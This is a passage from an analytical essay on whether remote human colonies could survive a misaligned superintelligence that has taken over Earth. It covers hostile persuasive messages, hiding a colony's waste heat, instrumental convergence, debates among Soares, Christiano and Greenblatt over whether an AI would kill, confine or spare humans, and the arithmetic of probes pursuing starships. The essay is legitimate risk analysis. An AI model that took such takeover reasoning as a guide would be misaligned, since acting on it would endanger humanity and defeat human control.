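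Critics defended the firewall. Leech's *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, a reply published by the SETI League, pointed out that alien hackers would have to guess how our machines work and would never learn whether a guess had come close. On assumptions that he considers generous to the hackers, a single attempt would have about a one in 10²⁰⁰⁸ chance of success. For the same reason, a reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), which summarises a later paper by Carrigan, argued that if a signal did work as a computer virus, that would be strong evidence that it didn't come from aliens.

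A more serious danger is a message that gets its readers to act for the sender. In a later paper, Carrigan argued that a message can easily be too large for its purpose to be apparent. He estimated that an education through graduate school would take up 1 to 10 gigabytes. He wrote that we might have to tie the chief astronomer to the receiving tower before letting her listen, as Odysseus was tied to the mast.

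Alexey Turchin describes such a message in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. It would contain a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, plans for a simple computer, a program to run on it, and some bait. Only the program is essential. The bait gives people a reason to run it, and might be an offer of medicine and energy, a promise of power over rivals, or a warning about an enemy, along with plans for a defence. Turchin thinks most people would see the danger but someone would always take the bait, and that rival groups might each hurry to run the program for fear that another would do so first.

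Checking the message beforehand might not be possible. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, accept that people could print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could harm them. But nobody can reasonably examine a message full of large diagrams, equations and algorithms without a computer, and if the senders had compressed it, unpacking it could mean carrying out billions of their instructions. They also doubt that people could safely study a received AI by confining it, because they would have to talk to it to learn anything and it could bargain with them.

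Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, prefers handling a message carefully to refusing to read it, and thinks the more immediate danger is that people will misread a harmless one or act on a mistaken translation. But he adds that well-compressed or encrypted data can be practically indistinguishable from random noise, so people may not know whether a recording contains anything.

### A message from Earth

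The general argument also applies to the settlement, where people would have as much trouble checking offers and designs from Earth as the Martian colonists would. In other respects, a message from Earth would be more dangerous than an alien one.

Leech's protection would largely disappear. An AI that took over Earth would have the designs of the settlers' early computers, and would know their languages, their history and what they feared when they left. It could write to them in their own language, so its message would have its effect as soon as someone read it. An alien message would take longer to understand. Garrett describes *A Sign in Space*, a project that transmitted a simulated one for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but needed another year to decode the picture inside it.

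By not replying, the settlers would regain some of the protection. The AI would not learn which arguments had worked or what had changed since they left. Over a few centuries they could design new kinds of computers and their language would drift, so Earth's records would become less useful to the AI. These changes would help more against hidden code than against persuasion, because people three centuries from now will presumably still want many of the same things, such as medicine for their children.

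The sender's likely intentions also differ. Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. That reasoning would not apply to a message from an AI that had already destroyed the rest of humanity. But the settlers might not know who had sent it. An invitation from a safe and friendly Earth would look the same as a good imitation of one, so the settlers would have to ignore both. If Earth turned out well, they could stay isolated for centuries unnecessarily.

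Settlers would find an offer hardest to refuse when their settlement was already in trouble. Turchin gives an example in which humanity has only a 1% chance of survival, and running an alien program has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of killing them. Running it would make survival 50 times more likely. Settlers with a failing reactor or a new disease could face the same choice. If the AI had observed the settlement getting colder, it could make its offer then.

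### Enforcing a ban

The safest policy would be not to record messages at all, but one person could break it. Turchin says that if a signal is strong enough, someone with a private dish one to three metres across could download it. The settlers would have the same problem with signals from Earth. A one-megawatt transmitter feeding a 70-metre dish on Earth could deliver roughly ten million bits a second to a one-metre dish at Pluto's distance. At that rate, an AI model of two trillion bytes would arrive in less than three weeks.

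Enforcement would still be easier than in Rendall's example of foreign radio. If the habitat had continuous metal walls, they would block radio waves, so a listener would need an antenna outside, where there would be few people and inspectors could look for it. But the inspectors would have to keep looking indefinitely. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone evaded them, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be 63%.

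The settlers could learn something about Earth without recording messages. Garrett, interviewed in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), distinguishes a plain tone from a signal that carries information, and Cooper concludes that a signal can't hurt us if we can't extract its content. The settlers could build a receiver that measured only the total strength of Earth's radio transmissions and recorded one number a day. They could also use a telescope to watch Mercury, which an AI might dismantle for material, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design.

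These measurements would reveal some disasters, but they would be weak evidence that all was well, because an AI might be sending Earth's transmissions. If the transmissions stopped, something would probably have gone wrong. The settlers would be reasonably safe from persuasion, but they would never learn enough to know when it was safe to end their isolation.

Even a settlement that ignored every message would be protected only from attacks by message. Turchin notes that such an attack makes sense when the sender is too far away to travel easily, and becomes pointless if ships can move at nearly the speed of light. A message from Earth takes hours to reach Pluto's distance, while a fast probe might take months. A message might be the only practical weapon for an alien civilisation in another galaxy, but an AI on Earth could send a machine and wait a few months for it to arrive.

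### Hiding the heat

A machine has to know where the settlement is to reach it, so the settlers might try to hide. They could stop transmitting and cover their lights, but they would still give off heat. Almost all the energy that people and machines use becomes heat, and a habitat has to get rid of it or become too hot to live in.

A million people using 10 kW each would give off 10¹⁰ watts of heat. Ten kilowatts is about four times the present world average per person, which seems reasonable for people who have to make their own air and grow food under lamps. A rock one kilometre across at the same distance from the Sun receives only about 670,000 watts of sunlight, so the settlement would give off about 15,000 times as much heat as the bare rock. Even 67 people would double the rock's normal heat output.

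The settlers would need large radiators to live in a rock that small. Without them, its surface would have to exceed 200 °C to shed the settlement's heat, instead of staying at about −229 °C. Either way, the settlement would emit enough infrared light that the James Webb Space Telescope could probably detect it from near Earth, if astronomers knew where to point the telescope. Existing surveys of the whole sky would have missed it, but a superintelligence could build better instruments and search indefinitely.

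A cold screen might hide the settlers from telescopes near Earth for a while. From the settlement, Earth never appears more than about one and a half degrees from the Sun, so they could put the screen on that side and send their heat the other way, out of the solar system. However, a single telescope beyond them could look back and detect the heat.

A bigger body would work better. The table below compares the heat from a million people with the sunlight that bodies of different sizes receive at Pluto's distance.

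| Body | Sunlight it receives | Settlers' heat compared with that sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 1 km across | 670,000 watts | 15,000 times as much |
| Body 100 km across | 6.7 billion watts | 1.5 times as much |
| Body 400 km across | 107 billion watts | 9% |
| Pluto | 3.8 trillion watts | 0.3% |

An extra 9% would be hard to notice from far away, because natural bodies reflect different amounts of sunlight and so vary in temperature. But the settlers would have to spread their heat evenly over the whole surface, because a good telescope would see a warm spot if it all came out in one place.

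They could also keep the heat inside. Warming ice from −229 °C and melting it takes about 630,000 joules per kilogram, so a million people would melt about half a cubic kilometre a year. If they lived 50 km below the surface of a large icy body, it would probably take hundreds of thousands of years for the melted region to reach the surface. A depth of 50 km is four times as deep as anyone has drilled on Earth, though weaker gravity would make digging easier. A settlement that deep inside a large icy body might therefore escape detection by distant telescopes, although waste heat rules out hiding in a small rock.

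But there aren't many places like this. Astronomers know of only about a hundred bodies beyond Neptune that may be 400 km across or more. An AI that suspected people were hiding in one could send a probe to each and listen for vibrations from their machinery.

### What Earth would already know

An AI that took over Earth might not have to search for the settlement, because it could look up the destination on the computers it controlled. Founding a settlement of this size takes ships, suppliers, contracts, insurance and years of planning, which would leave records. Passengers would also tell their families where they were going, and astronomers would see the engines.

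The founders could try to destroy these records, but they would have to find every copy, including those held by companies and governments that never agreed to the plan. They could keep the destination secret from the start if only a few hundred people left on one ship, but the settlement would then begin with far fewer people and skills. Publicity would help the founders raise money and find recruits, but a group that used it would have given up its best chance of hiding by the time it left.

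Moving after arrival would help a little. A habitat that left its recorded position at 1 km per second would be about 21 times the Earth-Sun distance from it after a century. An AI that knew roughly when the habitat had left could confine its search to a sphere of that radius. The habitat would need an engine large enough to move it, and Earth's telescopes might see the engine firing. People living deep inside a body the size of Pluto couldn't move it.

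### Many small stations between the stars

A more extreme plan would divide the million people among 10,000 stations in interstellar space, with a hundred people on each. Each station would give off one million watts, and nobody aboard would know where the others had gone. An AI that captured one station would learn nothing there about where the others were, so the stations' fates would be much closer to independent than those of ten settlements with known locations.

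These stations would be very hard to find, but an AI could search for them with self-replicating probes. Suppose a telescope could detect a station from as far away as Earth is from the Sun. The space within one light-year of the Sun has the volume of about 250 trillion spheres of that radius. Starting from one probe, the AI could make a searcher for each sphere in 48 rounds of copying. If each searcher weighed a tonne, an asteroid about 60 km across would contain enough mass for all of them. With telescopes that could see ten times as far, the AI would need only a thousandth as many searchers.

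Such a search would take a long time, mostly because the probes would have to spread out. Scattered stations could outlast an AI that made only a modest effort to find them, or one that broke down within a few centuries. But I would not expect them to survive a superintelligence that put the resources of a solar system into the search.

Fuel wouldn't be the main obstacle to building these stations. Splitting about 400 kg of uranium releases enough heat to run one for a thousand years. But a hundred people would have to maintain reactors, make medicines and replace every worn-out part, so Williams's objection about the need for advanced technology applies fully. No station could call for help without risking discovery. A station would also take 3,000 years to travel one light-year, even at 100 km per second, and an AI that appeared on Earth during that time could look for it along the way.

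A hidden settlement would also have to stay small. If its energy use grew by 1% a year, it would give off about 21,000 times as much heat after a thousand years, and a barely noticeable settlement would become obvious. The settlers would have to forbid growth and exploration for as long as the danger lasted, while refusing messages that might tell them it was over. As with the confined Martian town, people would survive, but unless the AI disappeared, they would have lost most of what humanity could have become.

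## A harmless settlement: would a superintelligence destroy it?

A settlement that an AI can find and reach may still survive if the AI has no reason to destroy it. For example, a million people might live around another star, or in the outer solar system, threatening nobody and wanting to be left in peace. If an AI that has taken over Earth knows where they live and can get there, it might hunt them down because it wants them dead, destroy them as a side effect of some other project, as road builders destroy an anthill, or leave them alone.

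Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to bother with hermits. That is probably true of hunting them down, but an AI could also destroy a settlement as a side effect of other activity, without any interest in the settlers.

### Taking the star

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still do harm. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers and energy, and couldn't prove any if somebody switched it off.

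Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned this into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily outgrow a silly goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because some things are useful for nearly any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading, since most people have good reason to fill in tax returns but no drive to do so. An AI might likewise take a colony's star simply because it had a use for it, and the colonists could not prevent this by being harmless.

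Even a superintelligence with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the AI will continue if it has nothing better to do and using the resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the argument is this general. Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this reasoning by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to keep its desires and prefer choices that leave less to chance, but he sees no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. One objection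 is that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a stronger position later, which is the main reason to acquire resources. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train AI systems to complete long, difficult tasks, and resources help with most of those.

In a short essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would take our resources even though space contains so many others. The AI can take both, and it will take anything that yields more resources than collecting it uses. It could kill people without touching them, because they would freeze if it enclosed the Sun.

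The same reasoning applies to a distant colony. An indifferent AI would compare the resources of the colony's star with the resources needed to reach it. In about a billionth of a second, a star like the Sun gives off enough energy to launch a small probe at half the speed of light. The colony's star is only one of about 10¹¹ in the Galaxy, but that matters only if the AI has some positive reason to spare the colony.

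An AI's impatience might protect the colonists a little. Bostrom considers an AI that values resources less the longer it has to wait for them, by a fixed percentage each year. He argues that it would still keep expanding, because it would discount the resources used for a future probe in the same proportion as the gain, apart from a constant factor. That factor would include the flight time, since the AI uses the resources at launch and gains only after arrival. But the factor would have to be enormous to deter the AI. If the AI valued a joule next year at half a joule today, and the flight took 40 years, one year of the star's output would still be worth tens of thousands of times the energy used for the probe.

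### What the side effects would reach

On Earth, an AI's factories might give off enough heat and pollution to kill everyone long before the AI did anything to the Sun. A colony would avoid this danger, even inside the solar system, because its people would already be making their own air and warmth.

They might also survive the loss of sunlight. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, a settlement that ran on nuclear power could carry on. A Martian city that depended on sunlight would need the AI to let through only the light that falls on Mars, about one part in 18 billion of the Sun's output.

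Settlers who didn't need the Sun would be in danger once the AI wanted the rock or ice they lived in. An icy body 400 km across has about one fifty-millionth of the combined mass of the planets, so it would be a poor place to start mining. But if the AI's machines doubled their total mass every year, they could go from using up one such body to using up all the planets in about 26 years, so being a low priority would not protect the settlers for long.

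Settlers at another star would be safe from side effects until the AI's machines arrived. That could take centuries, depending on the distance and the machines' speed. An AI that never expanded beyond the solar system would never harm them in this way.

### A possible rival

Soares gives another reason a superintelligence might kill people, whatever they own. A society that has built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious opponent to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this, especially if they tried to avoid being watched.

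A peaceful colony would have the same problem, because the AI would care about what the colonists could build as well as what they intended. A million people using 10 GW would have plenty of electricity for computers. Even if they promised never to build an AI, they could not bind their great-grandchildren to that promise.

Distance makes this motive stronger in one respect. If the colony were 20 light-years away, the AI would see it as it was 20 years earlier, and a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take another 40 years to arrive. A rival could therefore grow for about 60 years after showing the first visible sign of itself before the probe reached it. To prevent this, the AI would have to send something before it saw any sign of a rival.

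But a machine that reached the colony could guard it instead of destroying it. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that several superintelligent AI police for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. A million people's bodies use roughly 100 megawatts, which is negligible beside the output of a star. Fear of a rival is therefore a strong reason for an AI to take control of the colony, but a weaker reason to kill everyone in it. An AI that cared nothing for the colonists would probably kill them anyway, because guards can fail, but one that cared slightly could spare the energy to guard them.

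### An AI that wants people dead

An AI would hunt the colonists for their own sake only if its goals concerned humans, and most conceivable goals do not. But AI systems learn from human writing and judgments, so their goals are more likely than most to involve people. An AI that learned to want to end human suffering might decide that the surest way was to kill all humans. It would then have a reason to go after every colony, however remote or poor in resources.

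In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that if a misaligned AI takes over, a wish to kill people, or to change them so much that they are effectively dead, has about an 8% chance of causing deaths on a large scale and a 4% chance of causing extinction. He doubts that an AI would keep such a specific wish about the people now alive once it had thought its goals through. He also mentions that an AI might threaten humans to get something from others who care about them. Colonists could be hostages in that case, and distance would protect them only if the AI had enough hostages closer to home.

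### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Soares's argument is about an AI that does not care about people at all. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied beneath the essay that real AIs might care a little, and that this could be enough for them to spare people. He thinks killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing people is that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's growth, probably by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity already spends more than that on all sorts of minor concerns. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care even slightly, but not a 90% chance.

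Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it might replace them with a version it liked better, much as people who love nature might redesign it to prevent animals from suffering. He would count such a replacement as killing everyone. He also said he had not thought about the question in much depth and was not confident that humanity would get no future at all, since it might get a small one on an asteroid, or even around a star.

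The two continued the argument under another of Soares's essays. Christiano pointed out that humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent, and that they spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. He added that AI systems learn by imitating humans. Soares answered that there are many ways to respect somebody's wishes, and most of them could turn out badly. For example, an AI might give people whatever they asked for, and only the most careful might survive their own requests. Christiano replied that anyone trying to help a creature they could talk to would notice that it objected to being killed. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat toward the view that an AI might keep people alive and reshape them.

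Christiano is right that it matters how much an AI would give up by sparing people, and it would give up much less to spare a colony than to spare Earth. An AI starts its expansion on Earth, so a delay there holds up everything else, and the expansion of the universe puts some galaxies permanently out of reach during that delay. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. A full billionth would be about four galaxies, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count for probes travelling at 0.99c. The AI's probes could go around a colony, so the AI would lose only the colony's star, which is one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of what it could use, or about 400 billion times less than a billionth.

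Soares's worry about reshaping is also less serious for a remote colony. To save people on Earth, an AI would have to act, for example by building shelters or slowing its own growth, and it might do this badly. It could spare a colony around another star by staying away. But if the AI worried about a rival, it would want to send guards, and the colonists' fate would then depend on how it chose to treat them.

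### A small share can still be too much

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that an AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily give up a slight share of its resources for them. In the commenter's analogy, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their money on apples, but buys peaches every time. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the humans. Even if saving Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that would be a huge loss in absolute terms.

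Greenblatt replies that there are two kinds of caring. An AI might be willing to give up a fixed share of whatever it owns, which would save people even if the AI became very rich. Or it might be willing to give up only a fixed amount, which would matter less as it found better uses for its resources. He thinks AIs could plausibly have the first kind, as people sometimes do, while his critics expect a superintelligence to have the second kind if it cares at all.

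On the second view, an AI that left a colony its star would still give up about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. A million settlers would need only 10 GW, about one part in 38 quadrillion of the star's output. An AI that cared only a little might therefore enclose the star, leave the habitat running, and supply its power.

Another commenter calculates that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations, which would take all existing computers about 3 billion years. This estimate depends on a very rough guess at the best computer that physics allows. But if it is anywhere near right, an AI that wanted as much computation as possible would have a use for every kilogram, including the matter in the habitat.

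### Humans as specimens or bargaining chips

An AI that isn't kind might still keep the colonists alive to learn from them. They are the product of billions of years of evolution, which it can't easily rerun. If everyone on Earth had died, the colony would be the only place left where the AI could watch a living human society.

The colony's research value to the AI would be weak protection. The AI would already have Earth's libraries, medical records and genetic data, and might have scanned people's brains before they died. It might also learn all it wanted from the colony within a few years, or prefer to experiment on the colonists rather than watch them.

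Trade might give an AI a more lasting reason to spare people. It could expect to meet aliens one day, and some of them might pay to have humans back. Some writers also expect AIs to engage in acausal trade, which means bargaining with civilisations they can never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. An AI that took this idea seriously might spare people because it expected civilisations elsewhere to reward AIs that did so. It might also spare them because it suspected that somebody was running it in a simulation to test how it treated its makers.

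Greenblatt thinks there is a fairly high chance that some kind of trade would make it worthwhile to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cares about such bargains. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored minds to aliens, but he has found the more exotic theories unconvincing whenever he looked at them closely. Some buyers might also prefer frozen people or digital copies to a living colony, because these would take fewer resources to store and be easier to deliver.

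### What might happen to people on Earth

Taking all these considerations together, Greenblatt estimates that if a misaligned AI took over, about half of everyone alive would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
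| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A wish to kill or drastically change people | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| Total, as Greenblatt rounds it | About 25% |

Industrial expansion has the largest share even though he gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He also gives a roughly 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, might be racing other AIs, or might never get round to acting on it.

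These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. In a later comment he raised his estimate, giving industrial expansion about a 35% chance of killing more than half of humanity or doing something as bad to them. He kept his estimate for extinction at around 25%, but said it depends a good deal on what counts as extinction. For example, definitions might differ on whether a person whom the AI had copied into a computer without permission is dead.

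Christiano, who gives about even odds that a takeover would kill billions, thinks conflict is a more likely cause of those deaths than indifference. If several AIs were fighting for control, an AI that grew a few days faster might win a much larger share of everything, so it would have a strong reason not to slow down to spare people. A weaker AI might also have to kill many people, or threaten to, to take over at all.

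### The islanders and the colony

These causes matter because a colony is useful only if an AI might kill the people on Earth but not the colonists. The commenter titotal made this point to Rendall by comparing colonists to the Sentinelese, a small group who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and refuse contact with outsiders. Why would an AI bother to kill them? If it would do so to turn all available matter into computers, it would have the same reason to destroy a colony near Pluto.

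Distance has little to do with the islanders' safety. North Sentinel Island is only about 50 km from a city with an airport, and the Indian government could land there at any time but has chosen to forbid visits. But after the British founded a settlement in the Andaman Islands in 1858, most of the neighbouring Great Andamanese died, many of them from diseases the newcomers had brought.

Titotal's comparison works for some motives and fails for others.

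| Why an AI might kill people | Sentinelese | Sealed colony in the solar system | Colony at another star |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a disease or weapons to take over Earth | Probably in danger | Mostly out of range | Out of range |
| Its factories ruin Earth's climate | In danger | Safe | Safe |
| It is racing other AIs for resources | In danger | In danger if the race spreads | Safe until the race gets there |
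| It wants all the matter and energy it can get | In danger | In danger | In danger later |
| It fears a rival AI | Little danger | In danger | In danger, perhaps more so |
| It wants no humans to exist | In danger | In danger | In danger |

Colonists are better off than the islanders in the first three rows, because those dangers are greatest close to where the AI is working. In the next row, distance only delays the danger. The AI's fear of a rival makes the colonists worse off than the islanders. No AI would expect the Sentinelese to build a superintelligence, but a colony that can maintain spacecraft and nuclear reactors might manage it.

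A colony's value as a hedge depends on the chance that it survives when everyone on Earth dies. An AI kind enough to leave a colony alone may well be kind enough to protect people on Earth. A colony might therefore have a 75% chance of surviving a takeover and still add no safety, if it survived only in cases where people on Earth did too.

Greenblatt's figures can illustrate the difference this makes. If a distant colony escaped only the deaths caused by the takeover itself, it would reduce the chance of extinction from about 25% to 20%. If it also escaped half of the extinctions caused by industrial expansion, the chance would fall to about 13%. This might happen because some AIs would care too little about humans to slow down for Earth, but enough to leave one star alone. If the AI wanted every star, the colony would only delay extinction, though one that lasted 301 years would count as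 a success under Greenblatt's definition.

A colony therefore adds safety only if the AI's motive or ability to kill weakens with distance. The motive would weaken if the AI had local aims, such as Christiano's example of turning Earth into a giant data centre. It would also weaken if the AI killed people in a hurry during a war that ended before it could reach the colony, since the winner would no longer need to hurry and could be kind. The ability would weaken if the AI couldn't build probes that worked after a long flight, or broke down before launching any. If the AI wanted unlimited resources, could reach every star and cared nothing for people, a harmless colony would be safe only until the AI arrived.

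### Spared but confined

An AI that feared rivals but was slightly kind would have reason to let the colonists live but never let them leave. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that this kind of survival is a likely future for humanity as a whole. It assumes that AIs trained on human writing would care about us at least as much as we would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources.

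According to the essay, life in this future would probably be comfortable. People treat farm animals badly because they want something from the animals, but a superintelligence would not need anything from humans, so it would not have that reason to mistreat them. It could also give them excellent technology using few of its resources, but they could never get back the rest of the universe.

Commenters on the essay are less hopeful. One thinks the arrangement depends on a very narrow range of motives, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more. Another points out that people would not get to choose how they survived, and might end up as stored brain scans.

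If colonists kept their bodies and still governed themselves, much would depend on how large an area the AI left them. The table shows how many people each area could support at 10 kW per person, and how soon a population of one million would reach that limit if it grew by 1% a year. These limits are based only on energy, and the colonists might run short of materials first.

| What the AI leaves them | Power | People it could support | Time to reach the limit |
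|---|---|---|---|
| The existing habitat | 10 GW | 1 million | Already there |
| The sunlight that falls on a planet like Mars | 2 × 10¹⁶ watts | 2 trillion | About 1,500 years |
| A whole star like the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 4 × 10²² | About 3,800 years |

Colonists confined to one star would still have room for far more people than have ever lived, for billions of years. But they would have only a tiny fraction of what humanity might otherwise have reached, and the AI would decide what they could build. It might forbid powerful computers, or any research that could lead to them. Soares gives a low probability to a future in which humans survive with restricted technology, confined to one solar system. A commenter replied that an AI would lose little by not imposing either restriction.

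If the AI spared the colony, whether the hedge had worked would depend on what the colony was meant to protect. One of Soares's critics argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies. By that standard, the hedge would have worked, provided that the AI would not have spared the colonists on Earth anyway. Soares thinks people would change their minds if they reflected on it. If the colony was meant to protect humanity's long-term potential, it would have failed, at least while the AI remained in control.

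That control might not last forever. The guards could break down, or the AI could change its mind and release the colonists. It could also decide to take their star. If the chance of release and the chance of destruction were each one in 10,000 per year, the colonists would have an even chance of getting out before the AI killed them, and one or the other would happen after 5,000 years on average. If destruction were three times as likely as release, their chance of getting out would be one in four.

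## A starship that leaves before the AI exists

Distance delays a pursuer, and people who left for another star before anyone had built a superintelligence would also have a head start. Suppose their ship can keep them alive throughout the flight and they can found a self-supporting colony when they arrive. Suppose also that a misaligned AI later takes over Earth, learns from the records where the ship went, and sends a probe after it. When the probe catches up depends on the speeds of the ship and the probe and on the head start, which is the time between the ship's departure and the probe's launch.

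The ship would probably be slow. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a starship carrying couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. A ship that delivered 10,000 tonnes and braked with the fusion engine they assume for their probes would carry a huge amount of energy at launch, equal to 24 years of the world's current energy use if it travelled at 0.1c, 330 years at 0.2c, and about 150,000 years at 0.5c. In *Will we eventually be able to colonize other stars?*, Beckstead reviews the obstacles, from cosmic radiation to the size of population a colony needs. He thinks people will eventually overcome them, and that advances in AI, robotics and propulsion would make many of them easier to overcome. A speed of 0.1c is therefore a generous assumption for a ship that has to leave before advanced AI exists.

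### The pursuit formula

Let the ship travel at speed *v* and the probe at a higher speed *u*, both as fractions of the speed of light, and let *T* be the head start in years. After *t* years the ship has covered *vt* light-years. The probe has been flying for only *t* − *T* years, so it has covered *u*(*t* − *T*). It draws level when the two distances are equal:

vt = u(t − T), so t = uT ÷ (u − v)

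Multiplying this time by the ship's speed gives the distance from Earth at which the probe catches the ship:

D = uvT ÷ (u − v)

If a ship leaves at 0.1c with a 100-year head start, a probe at 0.5c catches it 12.5 light-years from its starting point. A probe at 0.8c catches it at 11.4 light-years, and one at 0.99c at 11.1. Nearly doubling the probe's speed, from 0.5c to 0.99c, reduces the distance the ship travels before it is caught by only 11%.

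Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *u* gives D = vT ÷ (1 − v/u), which makes the reason clearer. The product *vT* is the ship's lead when the probe sets off, which is 10 light-years in this example. A much faster probe makes up the lead before the ship can add much to it, so *D* stays close to *vT*. Once the AI can build a probe several times faster than the ship, making it faster still barely reduces *D*, which then depends mainly on the ship's speed and head start.

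| Ship | Head start | Probe | Distance from Earth when the probe catches the ship | Time since the ship left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 100 years | 0.8c | 1.0 light-year | 101 years |
| 0.1c | 10 years | 0.8c | 1.1 light-years | 11 years |
| 0.1c | 100 years | 0.8c | 11.4 light-years | 114 years |
| 0.1c | 1,000 years | 0.8c | 114 light-years | 1,143 years |
| 0.1c | 100 years | 0.2c | 20 light-years | 200 years |
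| 0.5c | 100 years | 0.8c | 133 light-years | 267 years |
| 0.9c | 100 years | 0.99c | 990 light-years | 1,100 years |

The distance a ship covers before a probe catches it is proportional to the ship's head start, and it rises steeply as the ship's speed approaches the probe's. With a 100-year head start, a ship at 0.9c would get 990 light-years from Earth before a probe at 0.99c caught it. That would take 1,100 years as measured on Earth, but only about 480 years would pass for the people aboard, because clocks on such a fast ship run slow.

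A civilisation without advanced AI is very unlikely to build that ship. Even with an antimatter engine, a ship that weighs 10,000 tonnes when it arrives at 0.9c would have to weigh about 134,000 tonnes at launch, including tens of thousands of tonnes of antimatter. Its kinetic energy would equal the energy the world now uses in 25,000 years, not counting the energy needed to make the fuel.

The row with the 0.2c probe is more encouraging, and also more realistic if shielding and engine weight limit probes to between 0.1c and 0.2c. A 0.1c probe would never catch the ship in flight, but colonists have to stop somewhere, and the probe can eventually reach them there.

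### Stopping at a star

A ship bound for a star at distance *d* arrives after *d*/*v* years. The probe arrives *T* + *d*/*u* years after the ship left Earth. The colonists therefore have this long before it reaches them:

T + d/u − d/v

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.25 light-years away. A ship at 0.1c gets there in 42.5 years. If the AI launches a probe at 0.8c 100 years after the ship leaves, the probe takes 5.3 years and arrives in year 105, about 63 years after the colonists. Colonists who travel to a more distant star at the same speed have less time before the probe reaches them.

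| Destination | Distance in light-years | Ship's journey | Time before a 0.8c probe arrives | Time before a 0.2c probe arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 | 42.5 years | 63 years | 79 years |
| Barnard's Star | 6 | 60 years | 47.5 years | 70 years |
| Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 | 105 years | 8 years | 47.5 years |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 | 119 years | None: the probe arrives 4 years before the ship | 40.5 years |

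The nearest suitable star gives the colonists the most time between their own arrival and that of a faster pursuer. Every extra light-year adds ten years to the ship's journey but only 1.25 years to the 0.8c probe's, which shortens the colonists' lead by 8.75 years.

Whether 63 years would give them enough time to prepare a defense depends on what arrives. If they doubled their industry every ten years, it would be nearly 80 times larger by the end. That might be enough to find and destroy a small replicator that still had to build a factory, but probably not a large fleet.

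The launch itself would give colonists at Proxima Centauri little warning of a probe. If they were watching the solar system and were able to detect the launcher firing, they would see it about a year before a probe travelling at 0.8c arrived, but only 16 days before one travelling at 0.99c. They might learn of the AI's takeover earlier, if it happened well before the launch.

### Kennedy's wait calculation

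The danger that a later ship will overtake an earlier one is an old theme in writing about star travel. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew spends 500 years travelling to Alpha Centauri and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later. If every generation expects the next to build faster ships, nobody may ever leave. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) calls this an incentive trap and calculates when a ship should leave to arrive before any other.

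His answer depends on how quickly ships improve. A ship that leaves a year later starts a year behind but travels faster. If speeds grow by 1% a year, waiting a year shortens a 1,000-year journey by about ten years but a 50-year journey by only six months. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile only while the journey would take more than about 100 years.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the general form. If the journey would take τ₀ years with today's ships, and speeds grow by a fraction *r* each year, then people who leave after *t* years arrive after a total of

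t + τ₀ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

The total is smallest when the remaining journey takes 1 ÷ ln(1 + r) years. This holds for any distance, as long as speeds stay well below the speed of light.

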